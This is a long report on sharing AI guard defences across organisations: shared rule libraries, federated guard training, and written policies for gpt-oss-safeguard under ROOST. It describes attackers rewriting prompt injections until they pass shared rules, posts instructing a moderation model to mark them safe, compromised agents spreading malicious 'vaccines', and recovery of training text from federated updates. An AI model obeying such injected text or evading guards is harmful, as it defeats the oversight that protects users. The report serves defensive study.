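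Another way to limit the build-up is to revise existing defences instead of adding new rules. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes HARD, which uses a language model to make the smallest edit that would fix a failure. Failures include an agent not completing a legitimate task, so the edits can also loosen a defence that blocks too much. In the paper's tests, hidden instructions succeeded 1.0% of the time, and agents scored between 91.9% and 95.0% on harmless tasks. These figures don't show that HARD is better than CAITLYN, because the attacks differ from those in Emerging, but HARD's way of counting failures seems worth copying.

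### When every subscriber installs the rule

Suppose 100 organisations subscribe to the library, each handles a million legitimate requests a day, and only one has seen the new attack. If all 100 install the rule, together they will block 1.6 million more legitimate requests a day, 99% of them at organisations that haven't seen the attack. This could still be worthwhile if the attack is spreading quickly.

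The average also hides large differences between subscribers. Many genuine installation guides include a single command that downloads and runs a program, which is the pattern CAITLYN's four rules look for. A travel agency's assistant will rarely read such a guide, but a software company's coding agent may read dozens a day. An expert reviewing a rule centrally can't easily tell how it will affect each subscriber.

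Shared rules are also easier for attackers to study. An attacker can subscribe to the library, read the rules and rewrite an attack until it passes, much as the simulated attacker did. The rewritten attack would then get past the same rule at every subscriber. Keeping the rules secret would make this harder, but it would also stop honest subscribers from checking what they install.

Each subscriber could run a new rule in shadow mode before enforcing it, recording what the rule would have blocked without blocking anything. CAITLYN already does this with rules it writes without a sample of the attack. Such a rule stays in shadow mode until it has detected at least one confirmed attack and gone seven days or 50 checks without a false positive. A hundred subscribers doing the same would give the reviewers much better evidence than 250 samples, though someone would still have to judge which of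 the recorded blocks would have been mistakes.

### Sharing in use and on paper

Liang and colleagues built and tested the parts of CAITLYN that run on one operator's machine. They describe the sharing channel as part of the software but report no results from using it. Uber already shares rules between its own agents. The Agent-Native Immune System, in which agents would protect one another, is still only a design.

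| | Who shares | Who approves a shared rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Persona Guardrail* | Agents within Uber | Human reviewers | In production; error rates reported by Uber |
| CAITLYN's library | Operators who opt in | Outside experts, after automatic tests | Rule-writing tested; sharing not tested |
| Agent-Native Immune System | Any agents in the network | Automatic tests | None |

*Persona Guardrail* gives each of Uber's agents its own list of permitted requests. A ride-booking assistant, for instance, shouldn't give medical advice. The agents also share a central blocklist of known attacks, so an attack discovered through one can be blocked for all. Because one company runs all the agents, it is much easier to agree on a policy and to find the person who can withdraw a bad rule.

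Every change to an agent's own policy goes through tests, human review, shadow mode and a limited release before it takes full effect. The paper is less clear about whether each new entry in the central blocklist gets a separate trial for every agent. Each entry should, because one that suits a ride-booking assistant may block legitimate questions to an agent that helps security staff.

In Uber's own test on a benchmark of 2,000 messages, adding a blocklist to a refined list of permitted requests reduced the number of messages wrongly allowed from 47 to 20, but raised the number of legitimate messages wrongly blocked from 36 to 82, or from 3.6% to 8.2%. The paper concludes that the list of permitted requests works better alone. Uber still uses a shared blocklist in production, but reports wrongly blocking less than 1% of legitimate messages there, so that blocklist may be narrower than the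 one in the test. Uber tested only direct attacks by users, not the hidden instructions that CAITLYN is designed to stop.

*Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes sharing defences much more freely. The last of its six proposed layers of protection is called collective immunity. An agent that meets a new attack would create a "vaccine", test it and send it to other agents. Each vaccine could be a written rule or a small change to a model's weights, and would carry an expiry date and a digital signature proving who sent it. The receiving agents would check the signature before loading the vaccine and measure afterwards how well it worked.

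The expiry date is a good idea because it would stop old rules from piling up. Shen and colleagues would also limit the combined false positive rate when an agent uses several weight changes at once, whereas CAITLYN's basic test considers one rule at a time. But their suggested limit of 1% to 5% would allow 10,000 to 50,000 mistaken blocks per million legitimate actions.

A signature also can't show that a vaccine is safe. An attacker who takes over a trusted agent could send a harmful vaccine with a valid signature, and no human would review it. A vaccine made of weight changes would be especially hard to check. Shen and colleagues recognise that agents might spread malicious vaccines, and *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns more generally that one compromised agent can pass malicious knowledge to others through shared memory.

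To describe how protection might spread, Shen and colleagues adapt a standard model of epidemics. It divides agents into susceptible (S), infected (I), recovered (R) and vaccinated (V), and the vaccinated group changes as follows:

dV/dt = δVS + ηH − ωV

The first term moves susceptible agents into the vaccinated group, the second adds agents as the system produces new vaccines, and the third removes agents whose protection has worn off. But the model never returns those agents to the susceptible group, so they disappear from the model. The agents added by the second term aren't taken from any other group. The model also has no group for agents harmed by a bad vaccine, so an operator can't use it to decide how quickly to distribute a new vaccine. Shen and colleagues have not yet run large-scale experiments to measure false positives or how quickly vaccines would work.

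## Training one guard model across organisations without pooling data

Sharing rules or attack samples can expose private details. Organisations that can't take that risk could use federated learning, in which they exchange only changes to a common guard model.

### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the standard method at Google, for data that stays on people's phones. At the start of each round, a coordinator sends the current model to some or all of the parties. Each party trains its copy on its own examples and sends back the result. The coordinator then averages the copies, and the next round starts from the average:

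new model = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (nₖ/n)·wₖ

Here w₁ is the first party's version of the model's weights, n₁ is that party's number of examples, and n is the total for all k parties in the round.

Suppose two clinics have 1,000 labelled conversations each and a hospital group has 8,000. One weight in their guard model starts at 0, and raising it makes the guard stricter about questions on drug doses.

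| Party | Examples | Share | Weight after local training | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 1,000 | 0.1 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| Clinic B | 1,000 | 0.1 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| Hospital group | 8,000 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Shared model | 10,000 | 1.0 | | −0.2 |

The shared guard becomes more lenient even though the clinics agree with each other and each moved the weight twice as far as the hospital group did. If only one clinic had changed the weight, from 0 to 1, the shared value would have risen to 0.1.

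The formula gives every example the same influence, as training on pooled data would. If each party took one training step on all its data, averaging the results would give the same model as one step on the pooled data. In practice, parties take many steps between exchanges. McMahan and colleagues report that this cut the number of exchanges by a factor of 10 to 100, but it also lets the parties' copies of the model diverge. The copies must also start from the same model. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two models trained from different random starting weights, the result performed badly, so organisations can't simply average guard models they have already built separately.

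### FGLGuard: learning from the pattern of agents' messages

*Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) presents FGLGuard, which applies this method to groups of AI agents working together on a task. One agent may read a malicious instruction and pass it to another, whose own messages look harmless. FGLGuard therefore represents each task as a network, with agents as points and lines showing who receives whose messages. A fixed model converts the messages into numbers that represent their meaning. A small neural network then combines each agent's messages with those of its neighbours and gives every agent a risk score from 0 to 1.

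Before an agent acts or gives its final answer, the guard takes the highest score among that agent and the agents that send it messages. If that score reaches a threshold, the agent can rewrite its output once, and the guard refuses if the new version also scores too high.

Each operator keeps its prompts, messages, tool outputs and message networks private. It doesn't send message embeddings either, because other researchers have shown that people can recover nearly the original text from them. In each round, it sends its updated model and a count of the agents in its data. After the last round, it also sends a risk score and the correct label for each of its validation cases, so that the coordinator can set a common threshold. These pairs contain no text, but the coordinator can use them to calculate what share of the cases was unsafe, which a company might not want a rival to learn.

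Yu and colleagues penalise each copy during local training for moving far from the shared model. They also change the averaging. The coordinator gives every domain, such as one benchmark or line of work, the same total influence, and splits that influence according to size only within the domain. If the clinics and the hospital group counted as three domains, each would have a share of one third. The weight in the example would then rise to 0.5 instead of falling to −0.2.

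### How it compares with pooling

In the first test, Yu and colleagues randomly divided each benchmark's training cases among four simulated operators. The table shows AUROC averaged over five runs, where 0.5 is chance.

| Version | Agent-SafetyBench | R-Judge | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator alone | 0.666 | 0.762 | 0.584 |
| Plain federated averaging | 0.705 | 0.850 | 0.653 |
| FGLGuard | 0.726 | 0.895 | 0.680 |
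| Earlier detector trained on pooled data | 0.695 | 0.810 | 0.676 |

Training together clearly helped the organisations. Federated training's lead over pooled training is harder to explain, since both use the same cases. It probably comes from other differences in training, such as the penalty. On AgentDojo, the lead is also far too small to be meaningful, because the test had only 47 cases.

In the second test, eight simulated operators, two in each of four domains, trained one guard model for all the domains. This mix of domains makes the test closer to the situation federation is meant for.

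| Version | Tool injection | Agent-SafetyBench | R-Judge | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated | 0.998 | 0.673 | 0.797 | 0.589 |
| Pooled | 0.998 | 0.662 | 0.798 | 0.619 |

The federated guard scored within 0.03 of the guard trained on pooled data in every domain. Guards trained on a single other domain averaged only 0.537 to 0.573, so an operator can't simply use a guard from a different domain.

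But the pooled guard is a low standard to match on AgentDojo, because 0.589 and 0.619 are both close to chance. In the first test, a single operator with only AgentDojo cases scored 0.584. On Agent-SafetyBench, the four-domain guard scored 0.673 and one operator alone scored 0.666. The comparison is rough because the amounts of training data differ, but it suggests that an operator that joined a mixed federation gained little on its own kind of work and mainly gained protection against what the others had seen.

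Yu and colleagues report that weighting by size instead of by domain lowered the score on R-Judge from 0.797 to 0.713 and on AgentDojo from 0.589 to 0.519. A drop is plausible, but the published set-up gives every domain 1,000 agents, so weighting by number of agents would have changed nothing. They may have weighted by number of cases instead, which varied, with 250 from Agent-SafetyBench and only 80 from AgentDojo.

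A further experiment measured how much federated training suffers when operators have different kinds of cases. In the most extreme split, each operator had cases of only one type, and half the operators had no unsafe cases. FGLGuard's method scored 0.578, compared with 0.522 for plain averaging and 0.509 for operators training alone, while pooled training stayed at about 0.7. The penalty helped, but federated training still lost most of the benefit of pooling.

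### The cost to legitimate work

In a live test on AgentDojo, FGLGuard reduced the share of successful attacks from 40.1% to 23.0%. The agents completed 65.0% of harmless tasks with the guard and 57.5% without it. This increase is probably noise, because Yu and colleagues ran the test only once and a guard that blocks or rewrites answers is unlikely to make agents better at harmless tasks.

Yu and colleagues also ran FGLGuard on six sets of harmless tasks, including mathematics, science and programming. It blocked 0% to 5% of them, compared with 17% to 54% for a general language model acting as judge, and lowered accuracy by at most 4.2 percentage points. But they had first set its threshold on similar harmless tasks so that it would block no more than 5%, which is still a lot for a busy service. The live test used a looser limit of 10%.

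Few blocked answers pass a second check after being rewritten (only 6 of 74 in one test). The guard does need little compute, though. It has half a million parameters and takes about 50 milliseconds per check on an ordinary processor.

### Harmful examples in the parties' own data

A coordinator that can't see the training data can't remove bad examples from it. Noh and Baek (2025), in *Responsible Federated LLMs via Safety Filtering and Constitutional AI*, tested the effect of leaving them in when 20 parties jointly train a chatbot. Each party had 1,000 answers to sensitive questions, 30% of them harmful. An ordinary question from a well-meaning user can get a harmful answer, for example when the user asks about a company's shares and the chatbot strongly recommends them without mentioning any risk.

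Noh and Baek tried two remedies. The first was a safety filter that each party runs on its data before training. The filter was a version of Llama Guard 3. They trained it centrally on 20,000 labelled answers and sent it to the parties, so only the chatbot's training was federated. The second was constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles and then trains on the revisions. The coordinator did this briefly in each round, which took 3.2 minutes instead of 80.

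The table gives results with plain federated averaging. AdvBench measures the share of harmless responses to dangerous requests, HHH measures how often the model picks the safer of two answers, and MT-Bench rates helpfulness from 1 to 10.

| Model | AdvBench | HHH | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before federated training | 99.6% | 60.0% | 6.8 |
| Federated training | 72.5% | 49.3% | 2.7 |
| With the filter | 81.2% | 51.8% | 2.4 |
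| With constitutional AI | 96.2% | 57.3% | 5.8 |
| With both | 96.3% | 63.7% | 6.1 |

Most of the safety improvement came from Constitutional AI. The filter was weak. It caught 73.7% of the harmful answers, and only 56.7% of what it removed was harmful. At these rates, it would remove about 221 of a party's 300 harmful answers and 169 of its 700 acceptable ones, and roughly 13% of the remaining data would still be harmful. Without its extra training, Llama Guard 3 caught only 0.5% of the harmful answers, so the parties couldn't have relied on the standard version.

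The original model was still more helpful than any federated version and did better on AdvBench, so a party would have been better off on those two measures if it had never joined. The experiment shows that the coordinator can repair much of the damage from bad data, but the parties had little useful knowledge to share. AdvBench is also a crude measure, since responses are scored by checking for particular phrases, and a model that always refused would get full marks.

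### What an update can reveal

Training changes a model in ways that depend on the training text, so someone who sees the changes can sometimes work out the text. McMahan and colleagues warned in 2016 that updates to some simple models reveal exactly which words a user has typed. *DAGER* (2024) describes near-perfect recovery of batches of up to 128 texts from updates to the language model LLaMa-2. In federated learning, a curious coordinator could use that attack if it sees each party's update separately.

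Another participant sees only the average, which mixes everyone's text together. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) still recovered exact sentences from it in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*. Their attacker follows the training rules but compares the shared model before and after a round to calculate the average change, then subtracts his own contribution. From what remains in the part of the model that represents individual words, he learns which words the others used, and he assembles these into likely sentences. For each sentence, he calculates how training on it would have changed the model, and he keeps it if that change is present in the average. He then removes the effects of the confirmed sentences, which makes the rest easier to find, and repeats the process.

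In one test with 128 short sentences, the first pass recovered 51 and repeated passes raised the total to 100. The attack recovered up to 80.2% of sentences even from averages that combined too much text for earlier methods. It recovered only about 40% at 512 sentences and almost none with much more text, and it did worse on long passages. A few clinics that share small updates are therefore at greater risk than large organisations that combine thousands of conversations in every round.

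The threat to guard models is uncertain. Shrikanth and colleagues attacked models trained to predict every next word, whereas a guard may be trained only to give a verdict. In *SoK*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) reviewed earlier attacks of this kind and concluded that they pose a limited threat to practical systems. The newer attack weakens that conclusion, because changing the number of local training steps and the learning rate didn't stop it. Even a small risk deserves attention, because the training data may include people's messages about self-harm or crime.

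Sending less of the model doesn't necessarily protect the parties' text. Many federated systems, including Noh and Baek's, use LoRA and exchange only the added weights. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) shows that a dishonest coordinator can still recover text if it first gives the parties a specially altered base model. *Hear No Evil* (2025) argues that parties can detect such tampering by running statistical checks on the model before training. They could also download the base model directly from its publisher.

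*SafeLM* (2026) combines federated training with encryption that lets a coordinator add up participants' updates without reading them, and reports 98.0% accuracy in detecting harm. The encryption protects each participant from the coordinator, but not from other participants if they receive the averaged model, because Shrikanth and colleagues' attacker needs only that model.

Adding random noise to the updates is a more promising defence. When Shrikanth and colleagues tried it, the attack recovered nothing at any noise level they tested. Capping the size of the updates made no difference to the attack. However, noise usually makes a model less accurate, and FGLGuard's training procedure doesn't include any. FGLGuard's scores on some benchmarks are already close to chance, so even a small loss of accuracy could make it no better than guessing on them.

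The finished guard can also leak information about its training data. In *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone who already has a conversation can tell that a classifier was trained on it. Their attack on a classifier that detects users in distress identified 19% of the distress conversations used in training, at a false positive rate of 5%. Borderline conversations were the most exposed, perhaps because the classifier had memorised them instead of learning a general rule. These are also the cases that organisations would most like to learn from together. The experiment didn't involve federated training, but every party in a federation holds the final model and can study it. Hughes and colleagues found that adding noise to the classifier's output reduces the risk of identifying training conversations.

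### Guardian-FC: a monitor for the joint computation

Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for adding noise to protect data, sets a fixed "privacy budget" that limits how much anyone can learn about one person's data. Each released result uses up part of this budget, so parties that rely on such noise have to track how much is left. *Can One Safety Loop Guard Them All?* (Veeraragavan and Nygård, 2025) proposes a system called Guardian-FC that would monitor the budget automatically.

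Every second or so, each party would send a central monitor signed readings but no raw data. If a party exceeded its budget, the monitor would stop the whole job. If the coordinator found that a party's encrypted contribution was invalid, the monitor would isolate that party and let the rest continue. The monitor would record each command in a log that nobody could alter unnoticed.

Veeraragavan and Nygård describe how Guardian-FC would respond in three scenarios but report no measurements. The system would protect only the privacy and integrity of the computation. It wouldn't check a language model's output, so at most it could be used while training a guard model. Even then, a valid contribution could contain bad labels or come from a malicious party.

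### When parties label the same case differently

Averaging works best when parties disagree only because they have seen different cases. It can't settle a disagreement about what the guard should allow. Suppose three online communities train a guard together, two with 1,000 examples each and one with 8,000. In each community, 2% of the examples are jokes containing a reclaimed slur, a term of abuse that members of the targeted group now use among themselves. The small communities label their combined 40 jokes harmless, and the large one labels its 160 harmful.

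A guard that learns from these labels will estimate an 80% chance that such a joke is harmful, and will probably block it in all three communities. If the communities had equal influence, the estimate would be about 33% and the guard would probably allow the joke everywhere, but at least one community would still get a policy it had rejected.

Disagreements like this are common. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) reports that communities hold varied attitudes to reclaimed language and that automated moderation doesn't capture them. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) cites an earlier study of hate speech in which researchers, expert annotators and amateurs agreed only 14% of the time. Automated judges also disagree. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 check a sample of the labels on Agent-SafetyBench, and although it was supposed to apply the same standard as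 the original automated judge, agreement between the two was 0.38 to 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

FGLGuard's experiments avoid conflicting labels because one source labelled all the cases in each benchmark. Real operators would choose their own judges. Because they keep their data private, they might not notice a conflict and would see only that the shared guard had become less accurate. They could check for conflicts before training by labelling the same few hundred public or invented cases and comparing the results.

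### A private layer for each party

One reply is to share every layer of the model except the last, which turns the internal representation of a case into a verdict. Each party would keep its own last layer, and the coordinator would average only the others. All three communities would then help train the guard to recognise a reclaimed slur, but each would decide what to do about it.

FGLGuard doesn't include such a layer, so its results can't show how well one would work. The closest evidence comes from *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), which describes a model that predicts how offensive each individual would rate a text, rather than the majority's view. It was 22% better than the baseline at predicting individual ratings and 33% better at predicting how much people would disagree. This supports the idea that one model can serve people with different standards. But the model was trained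 on pooled ratings, so this evidence doesn't address the difficulties of federated training.

Small parties may have too little data to train a private layer well. In the example, each small community has only 20 jokes to learn its own rule from. In the live AgentDojo test, the four operators that trained alone and set their own thresholds got erratic guards. These let through between 15.9% and 39.8% of attacks, and some blocked almost indiscriminately because of their thresholds. A private layer on top of a shared model has much less to learn than a whole guard, but it could go wrong in the same way.

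A private threshold would need less data, but it would make the guard stricter or more lenient about everything. A community that wanted to allow reclaimed slurs would also have to allow more genuine abuse.

Organisations could instead federate only with others that do similar work. FGLGuard scored higher when all the operators shared a domain than when they came from four domains (0.895 against 0.797 on R-Judge, for example), though it also had more training data from the shared domain. Similar organisations can still disagree about particular cases. If a community can state its exception in a sentence, as the two small communities here could, a written local policy is probably better, because it needs no training examples and members can read it.

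## Sharing written safety policies: gpt-oss-safeguard and the ROOST community

A community that can state its exceptions in a sentence needs a guard model that can apply that sentence. A classifier trained on labelled examples can't, because it never receives the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a guard model that takes the policy as input each time it classifies a message.

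OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, with roughly 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Anyone may download, modify and use it for free. It is a public counterpart to Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. When OpenAI launches a new product, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. Safety checks of this kind have used up to 16% of the total computing power in some launches.

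### How to write a policy for the model

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* divides a policy into four parts. A gaming forum that wanted to stop members from promoting cheats might write something like this:

| Part | Invented policy for a gaming forum |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Return 1 if the post breaks this policy and 0 if it doesn't. |
| Definitions | A cheat is outside software that gives a player an unfair advantage. |
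| Criteria | 1: posts that offer a cheat or explain how to use one. 0: complaints about cheats. |
| Examples | "Message me for an aimbot" is 1. "I'm sure he had an aimbot" is 0. |

The operator sends the policy as the system message and the post as the user message. The model reasons about the case, then answers in the format the policy specifies, which can be a single digit, the name of the broken rule, or a verdict with a short justification. OpenAI claims that asking for a justification makes the model reason more carefully.

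The guide recommends avoiding words such as "generally" and "usually", stating which rule takes priority in a conflict, and sending ambiguous cases to a person. In early testing, policies of 400 to 600 tokens (roughly 300 to 450 words) worked best, although the model could give reasonable answers with policies of about 10,000 tokens. It can also apply several policies at once, but each addition slightly reduces its accuracy. A forum with rules on a dozen subjects therefore has to choose between putting them all in one prompt, which makes the model less accurate, and splitting them across several prompts, which costs more to run.

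### Scores and stated limits

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two models with Safety Reasoner, with a version of GPT-5, and with the general-purpose models that OpenAI built them from. For multi-policy accuracy, a model received several policies with each text and got credit only if it judged the text correctly under every policy. The other two columns give F1 scores on public datasets.

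| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Original model, larger | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| Original model, smaller | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The 46.3% score comes from a strict measure, which counts a text as correct only if the model is right on every policy. If each text came with ten policies and mistakes were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each policy would get this score. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the accuracy on a single policy is unclear.

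The extra training raised multi-policy accuracy by 11 to 14 points but scores on the public collections by only 2.5 to 4.2 points, so it seems to help most when the model has to distinguish between several policies. All three tests used policies that OpenAI wrote or adapted from its own. They don't measure how well the model follows rules that OpenAI would never have chosen, which many communities would want it to do.

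OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that gpt-oss-safeguard may be too slow and expensive to check everything on a large platform. For some subjects, OpenAI itself uses small, fast classifiers to find messages that might be relevant and sends only those to Safety Reasoner. A small forum could similarly reduce the number of checks by checking only the posts that members report, but it would miss harmful posts that nobody reports.

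The results on hidden instructions are more worrying. In one test, a user message tried to make the model say a phrase that the system message had forbidden. The smaller model resisted 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for its original version, and the larger model resisted 72.8% of the time, compared with 78.0% for its original. OpenAI considers these results less important because it doesn't recommend the models for conversations with the public. But in moderation, the user message is the post under review, and a spammer could add a line telling the model to mark the post as safe. OpenAI's test doesn't measure that attack directly, so a community should test for it before relying on the model.

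The model's reasoning can also misstate the policy it was given. A moderator who copies the reasoning into a removal notice might cite a rule that doesn't exist. It would be safer to have the model return a rule number and then show the author the text of that rule.

### What OpenAI released for teenagers

OpenAI developed the guide with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that hosts free safety software. According to a partner's announcement in ROOST's list of posts, Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord formed the organisation. ROOST announced the ROOST Model Community in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* on the day gpt-oss-safeguard came out. Its members exchange policies, test results and advice on using open safety models, and can question the models' developers at office hours every two weeks.

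In March 2026, OpenAI released six policies through the ROOST community for protecting teenagers. They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities, romantic or violent role-play, and age-restricted goods. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) credits two outside organisations, Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, with helping to define the policies' scope and difficult cases, but doesn't mention consulting teenagers.

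The policy on dangerous activities has four labels: one for allowed content and three for content that promotes a dangerous challenge, helps someone attempt one, or explains how to do a risky procedure at home. In its examples, a few added words can change the label. "Where can I buy Benadryl?" is allowed as a question about an allergy medicine, but not if the person adds that they want to try a viral challenge that involves taking too much of it.

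Some of the policy's boundaries are debatable. For example, it forbids instructions for piercing an ear at home, even with safety steps. A developer may well agree with this, but many parents might prefer that a teenager who will do it anyway knows to sterilise the needle. The policy is also roughly twice as long as the guide recommends.

When dangerous activities overlap with self-harm, the policy refers the case to "the relevant policy domain". None of the six policies covers self-harm as its main subject, so an operator following this instruction must find or write another. OpenAI calls the set a starting point, encourages developers to adapt it, and says it doesn't include all the policies and safeguards OpenAI uses internally.

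### Who can change a shared policy

ROOST's general rules let anyone propose a change to one of its projects, but *Project Roles* requires a maintainer to approve the change before it takes effect. Other community members take part in discussions but have no formal power over the decision. ROOST appoints a project's first maintainers, who can then appoint others, and it can replace a maintainer in cases such as misconduct or inactivity.

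ROOST also has final control of the online repositories that hold each project's files and their history. It argues that its open licences limit this power, since anyone who dislikes its decisions can copy a project and run it elsewhere. This gives organisations with technical staff a real check on ROOST, but it doesn't help someone like a teenager whose messages a policy blocks.

ROOST's public record may not explain every decision. Its *Platforms & Communication* describes GitHub, where ROOST keeps the repositories, as the public record of its projects, but acknowledges that people may make decisions elsewhere.

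OpenAI keeps the teen policies in its own repository, but its *Teen Safety Policy Pack* directs contributors to ROOST's. Outsiders can adapt and add to the policies, but OpenAI still controls its own version, which doesn't automatically change when ROOST's maintainers accept an improvement. A developer could then find two versions without knowing which to use.

### What people have contributed and used

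The largest addition is a policy on terrorism and violent extremism. It comes from the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against such content online. The proposal to add it was still open on 21 May 2026, and on 27 May ROOST listed the policy among those it hosted. ROOST warns that shared policies differ in structure and may not work with every setup.

Developers have also added models to the community that make written policies more affordable to use. Zentropi's CoPE-B reads a written policy but returns only a yes or no, without reasoning first, so moderators have to work out the reason for each verdict themselves. It has 25 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion at a time, so it can check far more posts for the same money. Musubi's PolicyLM has 1.7 billion parameters and scores several categories at once, each from 0 to 1. Ponak's *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the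 ROOST Model Community* describes another new model, which checks images as well as text.

It's harder to tell who uses the shared policies. SafetyKit, Tomoro and Discord tested gpt-oss-safeguard before its release. By December 2025, it had over 40,000 downloads a month, according to Chang, Jernite and Shen in *Open Collaboration in Action*. That figure shows interest in the model, but it doesn't show whether communities are adopting each other's policies. One organisation can download a model many times, and someone who downloads it may never use it on real messages. The figure also predates the teen policies.

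### The case for public registries

Giada Pistilli and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee argue in Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025) that open models are only a first step. When a few companies write safety rules in private, they will overlook some risks, and those gaps will appear wherever people use their systems. The people affected can't see, challenge or fix the rules. OpenAI let people inspect its model, but not the policies and examples that guide its own safety systems.

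Pistilli and Kaffee therefore call for public registries of community-developed safeguards, shared descriptions of risks, and governance by more than companies alone. They also want a wider range of people involved in testing, which companies often leave to experts. Hugging Face has an interest in this approach as a founding member of ROOST, but the argument doesn't depend on that. A registry would let a small forum start from a policy that others have used and its members compare the forum's rules with those of similar communities.

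Publishing the rules also helps people who want to evade them, as it would with CAITLYN's library of executable rules. A community could keep a few test cases or extra checks private, but its members would have to trust tests and checks they can't see.

A registry also needs evidence that its policies work. ROOST itself complains that there are no reliable benchmarks for comparing safety models, and it adds that models which accept any policy are especially hard to compare. The Christchurch Call Foundation set a good example by publishing test results alongside its policy. The foundation's *Approaches to Defining Terrorism and Violent Extremism* (2026) reports a test of gpt-oss-safeguard on 170 cases:

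| | Model blocked | Model allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the policy | 114 | 12 |
| Permitted | 0 | 44 |

The model caught 90.5% of the harmful cases and flagged none of the 44 permitted ones. The foundation rightly calls this a limited test. With so few permitted cases, the result is consistent with an actual false positive rate of up to about 6.6%. A news site that adopted the policy based only on the reported 0.0% rate might block thousands of legitimate articles and comments.

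The detailed results are more useful than the average. In one of the eight prohibited categories, the model caught 12 of 17 cases (71%), below the foundation's target of 85%. Five of its 12 misses across all categories involved lesser-known extremist groups that it didn't recognise. In four others, it identified possible harm but rated it as not serious enough to break the policy, while the foundation's experts rated it as a violation. An operator can fix the first problem with an up-to-date list of groups. The second requires clearer policy wording, or perhaps a discussion about whether the experts set the threshold correctly.

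### Testing with the people affected

Roya Pakzad's *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026) describes a project at Mozilla AI that comes close to the testing Pistilli and Kaffee want. Native speakers from Respond Crisis Translation judged 120 pairs of scenarios about refugees and asylum in English, Farsi, Arabic, Sorani Kurdish and Pashto. They scored the answers on six criteria based on people's rights. The project then wrote policies in English and Farsi to address recurring failures, such as unsafe referrals and missing disclaimers.

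People who know the subject can notice problems that a general test would miss, such as an answer that refers an asylum seeker to an organisation that doesn't exist or relies on a law that has changed. A guard given only the text often can't detect these errors, and in this project such guards sometimes approved claims they had no means of checking.

At a conference in June, 35 participants compared guards with and without tools such as web search. The two versions reached the same verdict 90% of the time. In one case, though, search revealed a factual error that the guard without tools had missed, and the verdict changed from a pass to borderline. Models with access to tools didn't always use them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched in every run, with an average of 4.1 tool calls, while GPT-5 Nano averaged 0.2.

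The native speakers helped identify the failures, and the conference participants selected and tried out policies. Neither role gives refugees power over the final rules. To give them that power, an organisation would have to let them reject a policy or demand a change, which takes more time and money than inviting them to a test.

### Why the same text can produce different rules

The same written policy can produce different verdicts depending on which model applies it. OpenAI gave six models the same policies, and the share of texts on which each model got every verdict right ranged from 32.1% to 52.2%. A community that switches from gpt-oss-safeguard to a faster model may therefore change its rules in practice, even if the written policy stays the same.

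A policy's language can also affect the results. Guards gave different scores when Pakzad's project tested policies with the same meaning in English and Farsi. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on general knowledge questions in 14 languages. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model scored 83.5% in German and 60.2% in Yoruba. These scores are weak evidence of how well the model applies a policy in Yoruba, but they give a Yoruba-speaking community good reason to run its own test.

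Software can alter a policy before the model sees it. Mozilla AI's documentation for *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a tool that passes the operator's policy to the model and adds a short instruction to end with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". OpenAI's teen policies specify their own labels, so a model given one through this tool would receive two different instructions about how to answer. The model may handle both without trouble, but the operator should check.

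The order of the rules can also affect a guard model's verdicts. *Latent Policy Guardrails* found that reordering the rules shifted verdicts by up to 7.4 points. Someone who groups related rules or puts them in alphabetical order would reasonably expect the policy's meaning to stay the same, but even this kind of edit needs to be tested with the guard model.

Long policies are another difficulty. Kazemi Rad and colleagues trained ADAGUARD on policies of 1 to 100 rules, which should help when a community keeps adding rules. But this doesn't guarantee that the model gives the last rule as much attention as the first, or that it accounts for how the rules affect each other.

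*SafePyramid* (2026) examines cases where one rule depends on another and where a policy introduces new concepts. The teen policies contain such a dependency when they refer cases to another policy. A community introduces a new concept when it defines a term in its own way. If a gaming forum counts account sharing as "cheating", the model has to use that definition instead of the usual one. A model that is good at recognising familiar harms may still be bad at applying new definitions.

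Some differences come from outside the prompt. The Christchurch Call Foundation points out that governments have no agreed definition of terrorism and that their lists of terrorist organisations differ. A policy that forbids support for "designated groups" will therefore forbid different things in different countries, even if the model applies it perfectly.

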